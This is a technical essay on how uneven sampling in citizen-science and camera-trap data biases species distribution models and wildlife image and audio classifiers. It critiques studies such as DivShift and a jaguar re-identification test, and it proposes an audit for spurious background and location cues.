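An iNaturalist user who walks for an hour and photographs nothing leaves no record, so analysts can't divide the number of sightings by the number of visits. Many distribution models for such data instead compare the places where people recorded the species with "background" places that represent the conditions available in the region. Analysts commonly choose the background at random. Phillips and colleagues proposed using every place with a record of any species in a "target group" of species that people look for and record in the same way, such as birds. Well-visited places are then over-represented in both the species records and the background.

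In the two-region example, suppose that a visit produces an average of four bird records of all species, for a total of 4,000 in the first region and 400 in the second. The species accounts for 5% of the records in both regions, so comparing shares removes the tenfold difference even if the number of visits is unknown.

Phillips and colleagues tested target-group background on 226 species from six parts of the world. They fitted the models to ordinary records and judged them on separate surveys that noted both presences and absences. Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a random site with the species above a random site without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Maxent, a widely used modelling method, target-group background raised the average AUC from 0.728 to 0.757. The other three methods improved by similar amounts. The average gain was modest, but about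 as important as the choice of modelling method, and it was largest where the records were most uneven.

The most striking case was the golden-crowned kinglet in Ontario, where most records came from the more populous south. With random background, Maxent's AUC was 0.34, so it usually ranked sites without the bird above sites with it. Its map of the kinglet resembled a map of survey effort. Using target-group background raised the AUC to 0.84.

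Some of the average gain may have arisen because the test surveys were often in the same sorts of places as the training records. A background drawn from those places could help a model simply by making its training conditions more like the test conditions. Maxent's improvement was more closely related to the unevenness of the training records than to their similarity to the test sites, but the reverse was true for the other three methods.

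The correction assumes that people record the whole group by the same methods. It also assumes that, once the model has accounted for its environmental inputs, sampling effort is unrelated to whether the species is present. Phillips and colleagues give the counterexample of a pioneer plant that thrives on disturbed ground. The plant really is more common beside roads, but people also record more there, and a model without an input for disturbance can't separate the two effects.

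A further assumption concerns the rest of the group. Botella, Joly and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in presence-only niche models related to sampling effort and species niches*, worked out what each kind of background leads a model to estimate when there are plenty of data. Let $f(x)$ be the species' true density in environment $x$, $s(x)$ the sampling effort there and $a(x)$ the combined density of all the species in the target group. As far as the model's form allows, the estimates approach

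$$\hat f_{\text{random}} \propto f(x)\,s(x), \qquad \hat f_{\text{target group}} \propto \frac{f(x)}{a(x)}.$$

Target-group background removes $s(x)$ completely but is unbiased only if $a(x)$ is constant. If the second region had half as many other birds, its 100 visits might produce only 200 records. The species would then make up 10% of them and seem twice as common there as in the first region.

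In simulations by Botella and colleagues, a target group concentrated in a narrow range of environments pushed the estimate for the species of interest out of that range. Both kinds of background did worst with generalists, species that live in a wide range of conditions. The team recommends choosing a group that is abundant across as many environments as possible, and avoiding the method for a species that lives where the rest of the group is scarce.

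Deutsch's study suggests that concentrating effort on a few species can make them seem to occur together more often than they do. It divided an area around Santa Cruz, California, into squares 33 metres wide and counted how often two species appeared in the same square, using other species in the vicinity as a baseline. This baseline, like a target group, is meant to allow for uneven visiting. Even so, Pacific newts and a genus of soil centipede shared 10.8 times as many squares as expected. Deutsch's likely explanation is a volunteer project on a 5.4-kilometre stretch of road, where people had recorded many dead newts and centipedes. The baseline couldn't correct for this because other species' records didn't reflect how hard people had looked for roadkill.

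### Complete checklists

eBird gets closer to dividing by visits because it asks volunteers to submit a list for each outing. They give the starting time, the duration, the distance travelled and the number of observers, and state whether the list includes every bird they were able to detect and identify. If it does, eBird calls it a complete checklist, and an analyst can count each missing species as a non-detection. On an incomplete list, a missing mallard may mean that there were no mallards or that the observer didn't bother to write them down.

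Complete checklists therefore supply the 800 and 80 unsuccessful visits missing from the records in the two-region example. They also largely remove the effect of uneven interest, as long as observers report the common birds along with the exciting ones.

A species missing from a complete list may still have been present. According to an article on eBird's site, "complete" means complete for that observer, and experienced birders detect most species at higher rates. The time of day also matters. The chuck-will's-widow is a camouflaged bird that calls at night, so its absence from a complete list made at noon is weak evidence that it wasn't there.

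In *Analytical guidelines to increase the value of community science data* (2021), Johnston, Hochachka and colleagues measured how much this extra information helps. They used eBird lists from the south-eastern coastal plain of the United States to map the wood thrush, a forest songbird, and compared seven treatments of the data. The simplest treatment used only detections. The most elaborate used complete checklists, thinned by location and limited to outings of ordinary length, together with details of effort. They repeated the analysis 25 times with different random samples, then tested the models on eBird lists from the previous year and on a standardised bird survey.

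The largest gains came from using complete checklists and giving the model details of sampling effort. The benefits varied by species and were clearer in larger samples. Incomplete checklists did less harm to models that use repeated visits to the same place to estimate occurrence and detection separately.

Complete lists and effort details don't provide data from places that no one visited. Johnston and colleagues reduced the influence of popular places by thinning the lists, and eBird's guide recommends drawing a set number of lists from each cell of a grid. Thinning spreads the data more evenly across the visited cells but can't add data for unvisited ones.

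### DivShift and its five partitions

These corrections apply to maps of where species live. *DivShift* (Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) assembled 7.35 million iNaturalist photographs of 7,607 plant species to study how volunteers' habits affect image classifiers. The photographs date from 2019 to 2023 and come from 11 states, provinces and territories between Alaska and the southern tip of Baja California.

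The researchers divided the collection in five ways:

- **Place:** wilderness or land that people have heavily modified
- **Time:** the City Nature Challenge, an annual event at the end of April in which volunteers try to record as many species as possible, or the rest of the year
- **Observer:** "casual" observers, with fewer than 50 research-grade observations, or "engaged" ones, with more than 1,000
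- **Political borders:** one state or province or another
- **Species frequency:** all the pictures of common species, or at most 300 of each

People visited some types of land much more than others. Wilderness makes up about 48% of the land in these states, but only 1.9% of the pictures came from it, according to the paper's table of image counts (the text gives about 6%). Heavily modified land makes up about 37% of the area, and 90% of the pictures came from it.

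Sierra and colleagues then trained a small image network, ResNet-18, on research-grade pictures from one group and tested it on held-out pictures from that group and another. They tested each network only on species in its training set. The table gives accuracy on the other group minus accuracy on the network's own group. "Label shift" measures how much the mix of species differs between the two groups, from 0 to 100.

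| Training group (research-grade images) | Test group | Change per picture (points) | Change per species (points) | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual observers (0.66 million) | Engaged observers | −23.1 | −12.5 | 26.7 |
| Engaged observers (2.32 million) | Casual observers | +4.9 | +3.8 | 33.2 |
| Wilderness (0.08 million) | Modified land | −35.3 | −15.4 | 49.3 |
| Modified land (4.28 million) | Wilderness | −11.3 | +6.9 | 71.9 |
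| City Nature Challenge (0.25 million) | Other dates | −17.9 | −10.0 | 19.5 |
| Other dates (4.48 million) | City Nature Challenge | +1.9 | +9.2 | 36.4 |
| California (2.56 million) | British Columbia | −29.1 | −15.2 | 79.0 |
| British Columbia (0.69 million) | California | −29.1 | −8.5 | 62.4 |

In the experiment on species frequency, limiting each species to 300 training pictures lowered accuracy on frequently recorded species from 70.9% to 55.0% and raised it on rare ones from 24.7% to 26.6%. Both networks were tested on the same pictures. We would expect these changes if a network labels uncertain pictures as over-recorded species. But the limit also removed more than half of the training pictures, which could explain much of the loss on the frequent species.

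### Whether the biases hurt less than expected

In every transfer, accuracy fell by less than the label shift, so Sierra and colleagues call all the biases weak.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because points of accuracy and units of label shift measure different things. Suppose a training set is 90% oaks and 10% maples, and the test set is half of each, which gives a label shift of 38. A network that recognises both trees perfectly loses no accuracy, while one that always answers "oak" falls from 90% to 50%, a loss of 40 points. By the paper's rule, the bias is weak for the first network and strong for the second, although the pictures are the same.

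The verdict also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The paper's main text calls its measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but its supplement describes the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the divergence's square root. On the divergence scale, the shift from casual to engaged observers would be roughly 11 instead of 26.7, assuming the training and test pictures differ by chance as much as they do in the paper's random split. The 23.1-point loss would then count as a strong bias.

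The difference between the two directions is a better starting point. Suppose that any network is $d$ points more accurate on casual observers' pictures, and $h$ points more accurate on pictures from the kind of observer it was trained on. Going from casual to engaged observers then changes accuracy by $-(d+h)$, and going the other way changes it by $d-h$. The measured changes of −23.1 and +4.9 give $d = 14.0$ and $h = 9.1$. This calculation is rough because it assumes that both effects are the same for a network trained on 0.66 million pictures as for one trained on 2.32 million. Still, it suggests that more than half of the 23.1-point loss arose because engaged observers' pictures are harder to identify. Consistent with this, Sierra and colleagues report that the network trained on engaged observers did worse on the pictures of people who had uploaded more.

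The same calculation for California and British Columbia gives no difference in difficulty and a home advantage of 29.1 points. Moving to another region therefore seems to reduce performance far more than moving to another kind of observer, though the mix of species also differs much more between the regions than between the kinds of observer.

Part of any home advantage may be an artefact of how the researchers split the data. They assigned individual pictures at random to training and testing, so pictures of the same plant from one observation could end up in both sets. The effect was probably small in the full collection. A network tested on whole held-out observations scored 69.8% on frequent species and 21.3% on rare ones, compared with 70.9% and 24.7% when they split the collection by picture. The effect could be larger in the smaller groups.

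The remaining home advantage could come from the species mix, the places, the seasons or the way people frame their pictures. In the per-species column, which gives every species equal weight, accuracy falls by only 12.5 points from casual to engaged observers, but it also starts much lower. For a larger network, ResNet-50, accuracy per picture fell from 71.1% to 48.4%, a relative loss of 32%, while accuracy per species fell from 35.2% to 21.1%, a relative loss of 40%. A different mix of common and rare species therefore can't easily explain the whole drop. None of these scores shows which cue a network used, and Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't attribute a change in accuracy to a particular bias.

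They nevertheless attribute the casual-trained network's weaker results to lower image quality, because these two groups were closer in size than the others. The engaged group still had 3.5 times as many research-grade pictures and about 1,650 more species. They suggest that developers consider discarding pictures from people with fewer than 50 observations, but they didn't test that policy. A test would compare a network trained on everyone's pictures with one trained on the same collection without the casual observers' pictures. To separate the effects of quality and quantity, they would also need to train on equal numbers of pictures of the same species from each group.

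## Predicting and detecting the cues before deployment

A drop in accuracy at new sites or with new observers reveals a problem without identifying the cue behind it. Developers can look for the cue itself before they release a model, and they can start before they train one. A practical audit has five steps:

1. List the collection variables in the field protocol and ask which of them could differ between labels.
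2. Test availability by predicting the label from those variables alone, without the pictures.
3. Test encoding by predicting each variable from the model's internal features.
4. Test use by removing or swapping the cue and measuring how the model's answers change.
5. Split the data by site, date, observer and burst instead of at random, and test the model on the groups left out.

### Reading the field protocol

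An auditor checks whether each instruction in the field protocol, which the survey team follows, could make one species' pictures differ from another's. *Essential tools but overlooked bias* (Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of Doñana National Park in Spain with 35 randomly placed cameras. Each camera stood on a wooden pole 50 cm above the ground and had an invisible infrared flash, so neither height nor flash type can distinguish the species. The site still can, and so can colour, because night pictures are black and white and some species rarely appear by day. Badgers, rabbits and hares hardly ever did, so a colour picture is strong evidence against all three.

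The list should also cover how people labelled the pictures. Egna, O'Connor and colleagues (2020) found in *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* that volunteers' accuracy depended on the camera's settings and the type of habitat, so wrong labels can cluster at particular cameras. Volunteers' own photographs and much of the web text used to train language models are collected without a protocol, so the auditor has to work from whatever metadata survive.

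### Availability and encoding

To test availability, the auditor trains a simple classifier on the spreadsheet alone (site, date, hour, camera model), tests it on held-out rows, and compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. Cramér's V is quicker for a single variable, but a classifier can combine several. The auditor should leave out anything unique to a picture or burst, such as a file number, because the classifier could only memorise it.

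Accuracy, like Cramér's V, can understate a strong cue when a label is rare. Even at the Swiss study's busiest heron camera, most pictures had no heron, so a classifier given only the camera's identity would predict "no heron" every time, as would a classifier given no information. Comparing the two classifiers' cross-entropy avoids this problem because cross-entropy depends on the predicted probabilities.

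To test whether a model's features encode the site, camera or observer, the auditor trains a linear classifier to predict it from those features, as Stojnić's team did with compression settings. But if one camera photographs mostly badgers, the classifier can identify that camera by recognising badgers, even if the features contain no information about the background. Using empty frames avoids this problem, and so would using the paired empty videos from the chimpanzee study.

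The result of one step doesn't determine the result of the next. A variable can predict the label without leaving any trace in the picture. A pretrained network may encode the camera model because of its earlier training, even if camera model and species are unrelated in the new data. A network can also encode the site while its last layer gives that information no weight. These tests can also miss a proxy, because the spreadsheet may lack a column for the important variable, and a linear classifier may miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly.

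### Removing or swapping the cue

An auditor can remove the animal from a picture to measure how well a model classifies it from the background alone. Swapping the background instead tests what the model predicts when the background and the animal suggest different labels, which is closer to what developers need to know. Any edit can also damage the picture, so the auditor needs a control edit that is equally disruptive but leaves the cue in place.

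Backgrounds are easier to swap in sound recordings, because a recording is the sum of its sources. For *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) mixed sounds such as coughing with unrelated backgrounds such as church bells, keeping the background 8 decibels quieter. They checked the mixtures by ear, kept 16,378 of about 50,000, and used these to test few-shot classifiers, which learn a new class from one or five labelled recordings.

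In the ordinary test, each class's test recordings had the same backgrounds as its labelled recordings. In the harder test, the backgrounds changed and also occurred with other classes. Many methods lost a lot of accuracy on the harder test, including some built on large pretrained audio models. Methods with similar scores on the ordinary test could lose very different amounts, so those scores were a poor guide to how much a method relied on the background.

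### Choosing the split

At a minimum, developers should keep all pictures from a burst on the same side of the split. Beyond that, the right split depends on how people will use the model. If they will use it on pictures from the same cameras next year, developers should hold out the latest dates. If they will use it at new sites, developers should hold out whole sites. For an app with new users, developers should hold out all the pictures from some observers.

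Results for each held-out site are more useful than an average, because a poor result at one riverbank can barely change the average. A low score may still come from pictures that are harder for any model, so the split can't replace the swap test.

### A small audit with invented numbers

Suppose a team wants to tell red foxes from badgers. It has 600 pictures of foxes and 400 of badgers from ten cameras, and its model is right 94% of the time on a random split. The records list each picture's site, flash type and month, and which of two volunteers sorted it. One volunteer specialised in badgers. All numbers here and in the table are invented.

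| Variable | Label predicted from the variable (guessing: 60%) | Variable predicted from features of empty frames | Accuracy lost in the swap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 75% | 50% (guessing: 50%) | Nothing to swap |
| Month | 60% | 45% (guessing: 25%) | 1 point |
| Flash type | 72% | 98% (guessing: 50%) | 1 point |
| Site | 85% | 64% (guessing: 10%) | 15 points |

The volunteer's identity predicts the label well, but the model can't use it because it can't be detected in the pictures. The month can be detected, probably from the vegetation, but doesn't predict the label. Flash type is available and encoded, yet the model hardly uses it. A team that stopped after the encoding test would have worried more about the flash than about the site.

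To swap the site, the team pastes each animal onto an empty frame from a camera that mostly photographs the other species. Accuracy falls from 94% to 76%. It falls only to 91% when the team pastes the animals onto other empty frames from their original camera, so the editing accounts for three points of the drop and the change of site for the other 15.

Finally, the team retrains the model with different splits. The model scores 90% on new dates at the same cameras and 74% at new cameras. This 16-point gap is close to the 15 points lost in the swap test, so the background is the most likely cause. But the swap is a harder test than a new site because it puts animals on backgrounds associated with the wrong species, so the background probably explains only part of the gap. The rest could come from new camera angles, harder pictures or a cue the team never listed.

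### Jaguars and their backgrounds

Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) used a removal test to study re-identification, the task of matching photographs of the same individual animal, in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* Ecologists use these matches to estimate population size. Every jaguar has a unique pattern of rosettes, so the coat is the intended target. The photographs came from a citizen-science project in the Brazilian Pantanal and included 1,895 training images of 31 jaguars and 371 test images.

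For each test photograph, the researchers had a model rank the other 370 by similarity. The score, mean average precision (mAP), is high when photographs of the same jaguar come near the top, and every jaguar counts equally. They ran the test with only the animal visible and again with only the background, then divided one score by the other:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{mAP}}{\text{mAP (animal only)}}$$

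Blacking out the animal to make a background-only picture leaves a jaguar-shaped hole, which reveals the animal's pose, size and position in the frame. Two photographs from one encounter may share these features. The researchers therefore had an image generator fill the hole with vegetation. They calculated the ratio both ways for 16 models that they had not trained on the jaguars. The table shows half of these models.

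| Model | Animal only | Background, hole filled | Ratio | Ratio with animal blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiewID-MSv2 | 0.292 | 0.151 | 0.516 | 0.848 |
| EVA-02 | 0.303 | 0.200 | 0.661 | 0.940 |
| DINOv3-ViT | 0.296 | 0.228 | 0.768 | 1.020 |
| C-RADIO-v4 | 0.253 | 0.198 | 0.784 | 1.221 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.209 | 0.209 | 0.997 | 1.058 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.199 | 0.206 | 1.034 | 1.009 |
| meFeM-B | 0.198 | 0.223 | 1.125 | 1.058 |
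| I-JEPA | 0.238 | 0.278 | 1.166 | 1.271 |

With the hole filled, the ratios ranged from 0.52 to 1.17, and three of the 16 models were at or above 1. ConvNeXtV2 was slightly below 1, at 0.997. (The count in the paper's text is three of 14, apparently because the full table lists two networks twice, with features extracted in two ways.) With the animal blacked out, 12 of the 16 reached 1, so the hole alone would have changed whether nine models reached 1.

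The outline is informative even without a background. Across 102 models, including many that the researchers had trained on the jaguars, scores on silhouettes alone were up to 86% as high as scores on cut-out animals. A cut-out jaguar also has an outline, so the cut-out score doesn't come entirely from the coat.

A ratio can also be high when both scores are low. A random ranking would score about 0.04 on this test. EfficientNetV2-M scored about 0.2 with either input, and the difference of 0.007 could easily be chance. Its ratio is high mainly because it is poor at recognising jaguars. DINOv3-ViT had a higher background score than EfficientNetV2-M but a much lower ratio, because it recognised the animals better. I-JEPA is more clearly sensitive to the background, since its background score was the highest of all 16.

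The same arithmetic can make training look more effective than it is. When the researchers trained DINOv3-ViT further on cut-out jaguars, its ratio of background score to animal-only score fell from 0.77 to 0.55. The ratio fell only because the animal-only score rose from 0.296 to 0.448; the background score also rose slightly, from 0.228 to 0.244. The paper's risk grades also depend on the ratio and count anything below 0.95 as low risk, including ResNet152, which matched jaguars 94% as well from the background as from the animal.

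The ratio also doesn't measure what a model uses when it sees the whole photograph. I-JEPA scored 0.238 on whole photographs, the same as on the animals alone and less than on the backgrounds. A better test would be to paste one jaguar onto the background of another jaguar's photograph and check which of the two the model matched.

A low ratio doesn't guarantee good results on whole photographs either. One version of MiewID-MSv2, trained only on cutouts, had a ratio of 0.14 and scored 0.531 on cutouts but only 0.088 on whole photographs. The paper's tables give different scores for a similar model on whole photographs, so the 0.088 figure needs checking.

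The background scores may partly reflect how the researchers chose the test images. They removed near-duplicates by comparing the animals cut out from their backgrounds, so two photographs of one jaguar on the same riverbank could both remain if its pose had changed. Splitting the images by encounter and allowing matches only between different days would show how much of the background score depends on such pairs.

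Training data clearly affects the result. MiewID-MSv2 and EfficientNetV2-M have the same basic architecture, but MiewID-MSv2 was trained on wildlife pictures and its ratio is half as large.

The researchers also tested whether the models mistook a mirrored photograph of a jaguar for the original. A jaguar's left and right flanks have different patterns, so a mirrored photograph shows a coat that doesn't exist. EVA-02, with a fairly low background ratio of 0.66, gave a photograph and its mirror image a similarity of 0.997 out of 1. MiewID-MSv2 gave them 0.752. Across 15 of the models, background ratio and mirror similarity had no clear relationship.

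### Explanation maps

An explanation map colours the parts of a picture that contributed most to a model's answer. Some methods calculate the map from the network's internal activity. Others, such as LIME, hide parts of the picture and record how the answer changes. Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026) recommend such maps as a standard part of testing ecological models in *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*. They distinguish plausible maps, which look sensible to an expert, from faithful maps, which reflect the information the model used.

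An expert looking at an explanation map can judge whether it highlights plausible features, but not whether the model relied on them. *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* (2025) compares four explanation methods on recordings of Bewick's wren, a North American songbird. The two methods that use the network's internals consistently highlighted the song, while the two that don't, LIME and SHAP, often gave inconsistent results. The paper treats the maps that highlight the song as better, but if the classifier had relied on background noise, an accurate map would have highlighted the noise.

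Bent and colleagues tested the maps on harbour seal detectors they had trained on 1,974 drone pictures from one site in Glacier Bay National Park. In a correct detection, the map highlighted the seal's lower body. In a false one, it highlighted a dark patch of ice with a similar curve. Collecting more pictures of dark ice seems a sensible remedy, but the map can't show whether the patch's shape or its darkness caused the mistake.

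They also edited images to replace seals with generated ice. The detections disappeared, which they take as evidence that the detector relied on the seal's detailed shape and not on its surroundings. The edit supports only the weaker conclusion that ice alone isn't enough to trigger a detection. After another edit, the detector labelled a boat as a seal, so it may not need much detail. Testing whether it also relies on the ice would require seals on a different background. The published edits and the maps also come from different detectors, so the edits can't confirm that the maps were faithful.

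Single pictures are weak evidence, so Bent and colleagues recommend summarising maps over a whole test set. For each picture, the auditor can calculate how much of the map's weight falls outside a box around the animal, then compare the averages by site, season and habitat. If the share outside the box is much higher at a few cameras, pictures from those cameras are good ones to use first when swapping backgrounds. A low share does not rule out reliance on the background, because a small contribution from the grassland can still change the prediction from jaguar to cheetah.

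### Finding cues that nobody listed

An audit that starts from a list of suspected cues can miss any cue that isn't on it. Scienceline's *When code becomes conservation* (2021) describes a detector for the calls of the stitchbird, a New Zealand species. The detector mistook running water for the calls, so a sanctuary based on its detections would have contained very few of the birds.

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents an automated search for such cues. The method silences short stretches of a recording to find the parts that most affect the classifier's output, and keeps roughly the top tenth. Six audio-language models then describe those parts. A text model condenses the descriptions from 30 recordings into a few concepts for each class, and the method keeps a concept if at least three of the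 six audio models support it.

To test the method, the researchers planted five cues. For example, they trained a classifier on applause recordings that all contained laughter, then tested it on applause with and without laughter. Each score below is the mean of the share of target recordings that the classifier recognised and the share of other recordings that it correctly rejected.

| Target | Planted cue | Score with the cue | Score without it | What the method reported about the cue |
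|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Nothing |

The classifiers learned four of the five cues, and the method clearly identified three of those. It also correctly found no clock cue for the dog classifier, which hadn't learned to use one. Averaging understates how much worse the classifiers did on the target recordings, because the other recordings were the same in both tests. The whole drop came from the target recordings, so the share of liquid sounds that the classifier recognised must have fallen by about 54 points.

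The recordings with and without the cue also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cue's effect. A classifier trained on birds without wind also did better on the windy recordings (0.845 against 0.762), so nearly half of the drop for birds may come from the windy recordings being easier to classify. By the same reasoning, wind was the weakest of the four learned cues, which may help explain why the method described it so vaguely.

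The planted cues were also unusually strong, since every training example of the target contained one. A real cue may appear in only some recordings, and 30 examples may not be enough to reveal it. The method makes false reports, such as "Explosion" for applause. But it also found "Crowd Noise" in the applause recordings, which the researchers hadn't planted, and 21 of the 30 recordings did have crowd-related labels. A person still has to decide whether a crowd is a proxy feature or part of what applause sounds like. The method is therefore best for adding candidates to the list, which a swap test can then check.

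### Whether the errors change the ecological estimate

Ecologists usually want to know how many species live in a place or what share of sites a species occupies, rather than the label of a particular picture. A classifier's mistakes may or may not affect those estimates.

Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, calculated ecological estimates, such as the number of species per camera, from both experts' and classifiers' labels. They used 176 cameras in Kenya and 148 in Nepal, and deliberately weakened some classifiers by adding wrong labels to the training data or removing training pictures. The number of species per camera stayed close to the experts' count when up to 10% of the labels were wrong or half the training pictures were removed. One correct detection is enough to add a species to a camera's count, so a classifier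 can miss many pictures of that species without changing the count.

Estimates for individual species were less reliable. Experts' labels showed that elephants and zebras in Kenya were more common far from buildings and farms, and even the weakened classifiers usually reproduced this pattern. For Grant's gazelle, which looks like the much more common Thomson's gazelle, labels from many of the classifiers produced an effect that the experts' labels did not support. In Nepal, no classifier reproduced the finding from the experts' labels for the nilgai, an antelope with only 185 training pictures.

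A correct estimate can mislead, as it did for sambar, a species of deer. Experts' labels indicated that sambar were more common inside the national park. The standard classifier missed this pattern, but some of the deliberately damaged ones found it. The researchers concluded that the damaged classifiers were increasingly labelling other species as sambar, and that these false detections probably produced the pattern. Across the experiments, a classifier's accuracy was at best weakly related to the accuracy of the occupancy results.

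Santoro and colleagues found larger errors in Doñana. They compared experts' labels for 51,588 pictures with those of volunteers and two classifiers. From the experts' labels, they estimated that rabbits and hares occupied about 24% of the area. The volunteers' labels gave 17%. EfficientNet, which they had trained mostly on pictures from the area, gave 55%, and DeepFaune, a ready-made classifier, gave 76%.

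False detections matter so much because rabbits and hares appeared in only 439 of the pictures. If a classifier mislabelled 1% of the others as rabbits or hares, it would produce about 510 false detections, more than the real ones. The standard occupancy model assumes every detection is genuine, so a single false one is enough to record the species as present at a site. In the team's simulations, precision (the share of detections that are correct) affected the accuracy of the occupancy estimate more than 20 times as strongly as recall.

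Confidence thresholds may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Bevan and colleagues discarded every label with less than 70% confidence, while Santoro and colleagues set DeepFaune's threshold to 25%, the lowest it allows. A stricter threshold would probably have removed many false rabbits. It would be less effective when a proxy leads the classifier to make wrong predictions with high confidence, as may have happened with the Japanese classifier's false sika deer.

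The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion, that AI labels can support accurate statistical models for quick decisions. The evidence from Kenya and Nepal is also encouraging for common species, but it applies to cameras whose pictures were used in training. Bevan and colleagues split their pictures by date, so every camera could supply both training and test pictures.

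Bevan's and Santoro's teams also added their artificial errors at random, whereas a proxy feature concentrates errors in particular places. Suppose a species is absent from 100 sites and a classifier makes 60 false detections there. If the errors fall at random, they make about 45 sites look occupied. If they all come from five scrubby sites whose background resembles the species' usual habitat, only five sites look occupied, so the estimate of total occupancy is nearly right, but the species wrongly appears to prefer scrub. To catch this error, experts need to label a sample of pictures from every site. The team can then estimate habitat preference separately from the experts' labels and the classifier's labels, and compare the results.

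## Choosing which cues to remove and changing the data

An audit can show that a model relies on where a picture was taken, but not whether developers should prevent that. Location is real evidence about a species, which is why field guides include range maps. Developers therefore need to decide which cues to keep before they change the data.

### The case for keeping location

Some species look so alike that a photograph can't settle which one it shows. Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, give the example of the European toad and the spiny toad, which tend to live in different parts of Europe. They trained a geographic prior, a second model that estimates how likely each species is at a given place and time of year without seeing the picture. For a species $y$, an image $I$ and a place and date $x$, they combine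 the two models by multiplying:

$$P(y \mid I, x) \propto P(y \mid I)\,P(y \mid x)$$

The prior raised accuracy from 60.2% to 72.7% on a benchmark of 8,142 species from iNaturalist. It raised a stronger image classifier's accuracy almost as much, from 66.2% to 77.5%. Accuracy barely changed on everyday categories such as "band" and "iPod", which occur almost everywhere.

iNaturalist now uses a prior of this kind, called the Geomodel. In 2023, iNaturalist reported that its top suggestion was right 75% of the time without location and 87% with it. Some of that gain may be circular, because the people who supply the correct labels also look at the map. One reader commented that California's three tree frogs are probably impossible to tell apart in the field, yet nearly all their identifications match a published range map. A prior that predicts the same map will score well on those frogs whether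 or not the map is right.

Location can also help identify species that a classifier has never learned. *ChiroEcho* (2026) describes a bat-call classifier that was trained without two pipistrelle species and had no label for either. Combining its predicted genus with the location gave the right species for 69.5% of recordings of one species and 95.4% of the other.

For camera traps, *Reviving the Context* (2024) argues for using the camera's coordinates, the time and the species' place in the tree of life. In *DeLoCo*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to use the background at each camera as well as the animal, giving priority to pictures from locations with few species. It did better than eight other methods on two camera-trap datasets. The weighting makes sense for a fixed camera, since a background where only three species have appeared narrows the possible answers a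 great deal. But a fourth species would also be easiest to mistake for one of those three at such a location.

### When location hides what a survey should find

Mac Aodha's team trained the prior to treat a species as absent wherever nobody had recorded it. They call this a very strong assumption but accept it because it lets the prior rule out wrong answers aggressively. The prior can also rule out the right answer when a species turns up somewhere new. Suppose a photograph of an invasive spider favours that species over a local one by 200 to 1, but the prior favours the local species by 10,000 to 1. Combining the two wrongly favours the local species by 50 to 1.

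According to iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?*, the site by default suggests only species that the Geomodel predicts in the area, unless none of them looks like the picture. This filter keeps the correct species for 94 out of 100 observations. The other six are unlikely to be a random sample, since the Geomodel is weakest where it has few records. *Geomodel Hexagons Still Lacking Basic Error Checking*, a post on iNaturalist's forum, describes a case in Sequoia National Park where the site failed to suggest a shrub with many records there and instead suggested a related shrub that nobody had recorded in the park.

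Missing new arrivals would be a serious problem, because volunteers often find them first. The Wildlife Society summarises a study of 687 first records of species in 30 European countries. Half of the time, the species appeared on citizen-science platforms before it appeared in the scientific literature.

The same prior can help find unusual records if people use it to choose what to check. iNaturalist sent the 223 most unusual of 2.1 million dragonfly observations to an expert, who found that 197 were misidentified. The other 26 included a skimmer in Colorado that extended its species' known range. iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations* (2024) describes a tool that lets volunteers look for unusual observations of any species in the model. The tool flags sightings in Boston of Joro spiders, an Asian species spreading through the south-eastern United States. It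 also wrongly flags an established population of Italian cave salamanders in Germany, despite more than 60 observations there.

This kind of check works only if the record still has the unexpected name. If the prior has already changed "Joro spider" to a local species, the record looks ordinary and nobody reviews it.

Moving a camera 50 metres to another tree hardly changes its coordinates, so a geographic prior works as well as before. But a classifier that had learned the old scenery loses that cue, and may be misled if the new scene resembles another site with different animals.

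### Deciding cue by cue

A usable rule is to keep a cue if its link to the label will hold where the model is used, and to report results with and without it. An app that helps hikers name common plants can use a species' known range, but a survey of invasive plants can't rely on it, because the survey is meant to detect changes in range. The boulder in front of a camera may be an acceptable cue for sorting this month's pictures from that camera, but not for pictures from any other site.

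The background of an image can contain both cues worth keeping and cues worth removing. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) divide the background of wildlife camera images into habitat and scene detail. Habitat, such as savanna or forest, helps to predict the species at any camera, while details such as the number of trees in the frame predict it only at the cameras in the training set, by coincidence.

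Results with and without location are easy to report when the system uses location in a separate step. SpeciesNet, Google's openly released camera-trap classifier, applies its country filter only at the end, according to a copy of its documentation hosted by Socket, so a user can run the same pictures with and without the filter. Similarly, *CUBE* (2026) measures how far an insect record is from a species' usual locations without altering the image network, and uses that distance to help decide whether the insect belongs to a species the network wasn't trained to recognize.

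Developers should also score out-of-range records separately. If one record in 1,000 is out of range, a system that gets them all wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy.

A separate prior doesn't help much if the image classifier has already learned the scenery. The formula assumes that, for a given species, the picture and the location are independent, and Mac Aodha's team acknowledge that backgrounds can break this assumption. In the earlier example with coyotes and bobcats, site A gives odds of nine to one for a coyote. A clear picture of a bobcat gives odds of 19 to one for a bobcat, so the combined odds should favor a bobcat by about two to one. If the classifier has also learned the site's odds, they are counted twice, as 81 to one, and the result favors a coyote by more than four to one. Developers who want to keep location as a prior have an extra reason to remove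 scenery from the image classifier.

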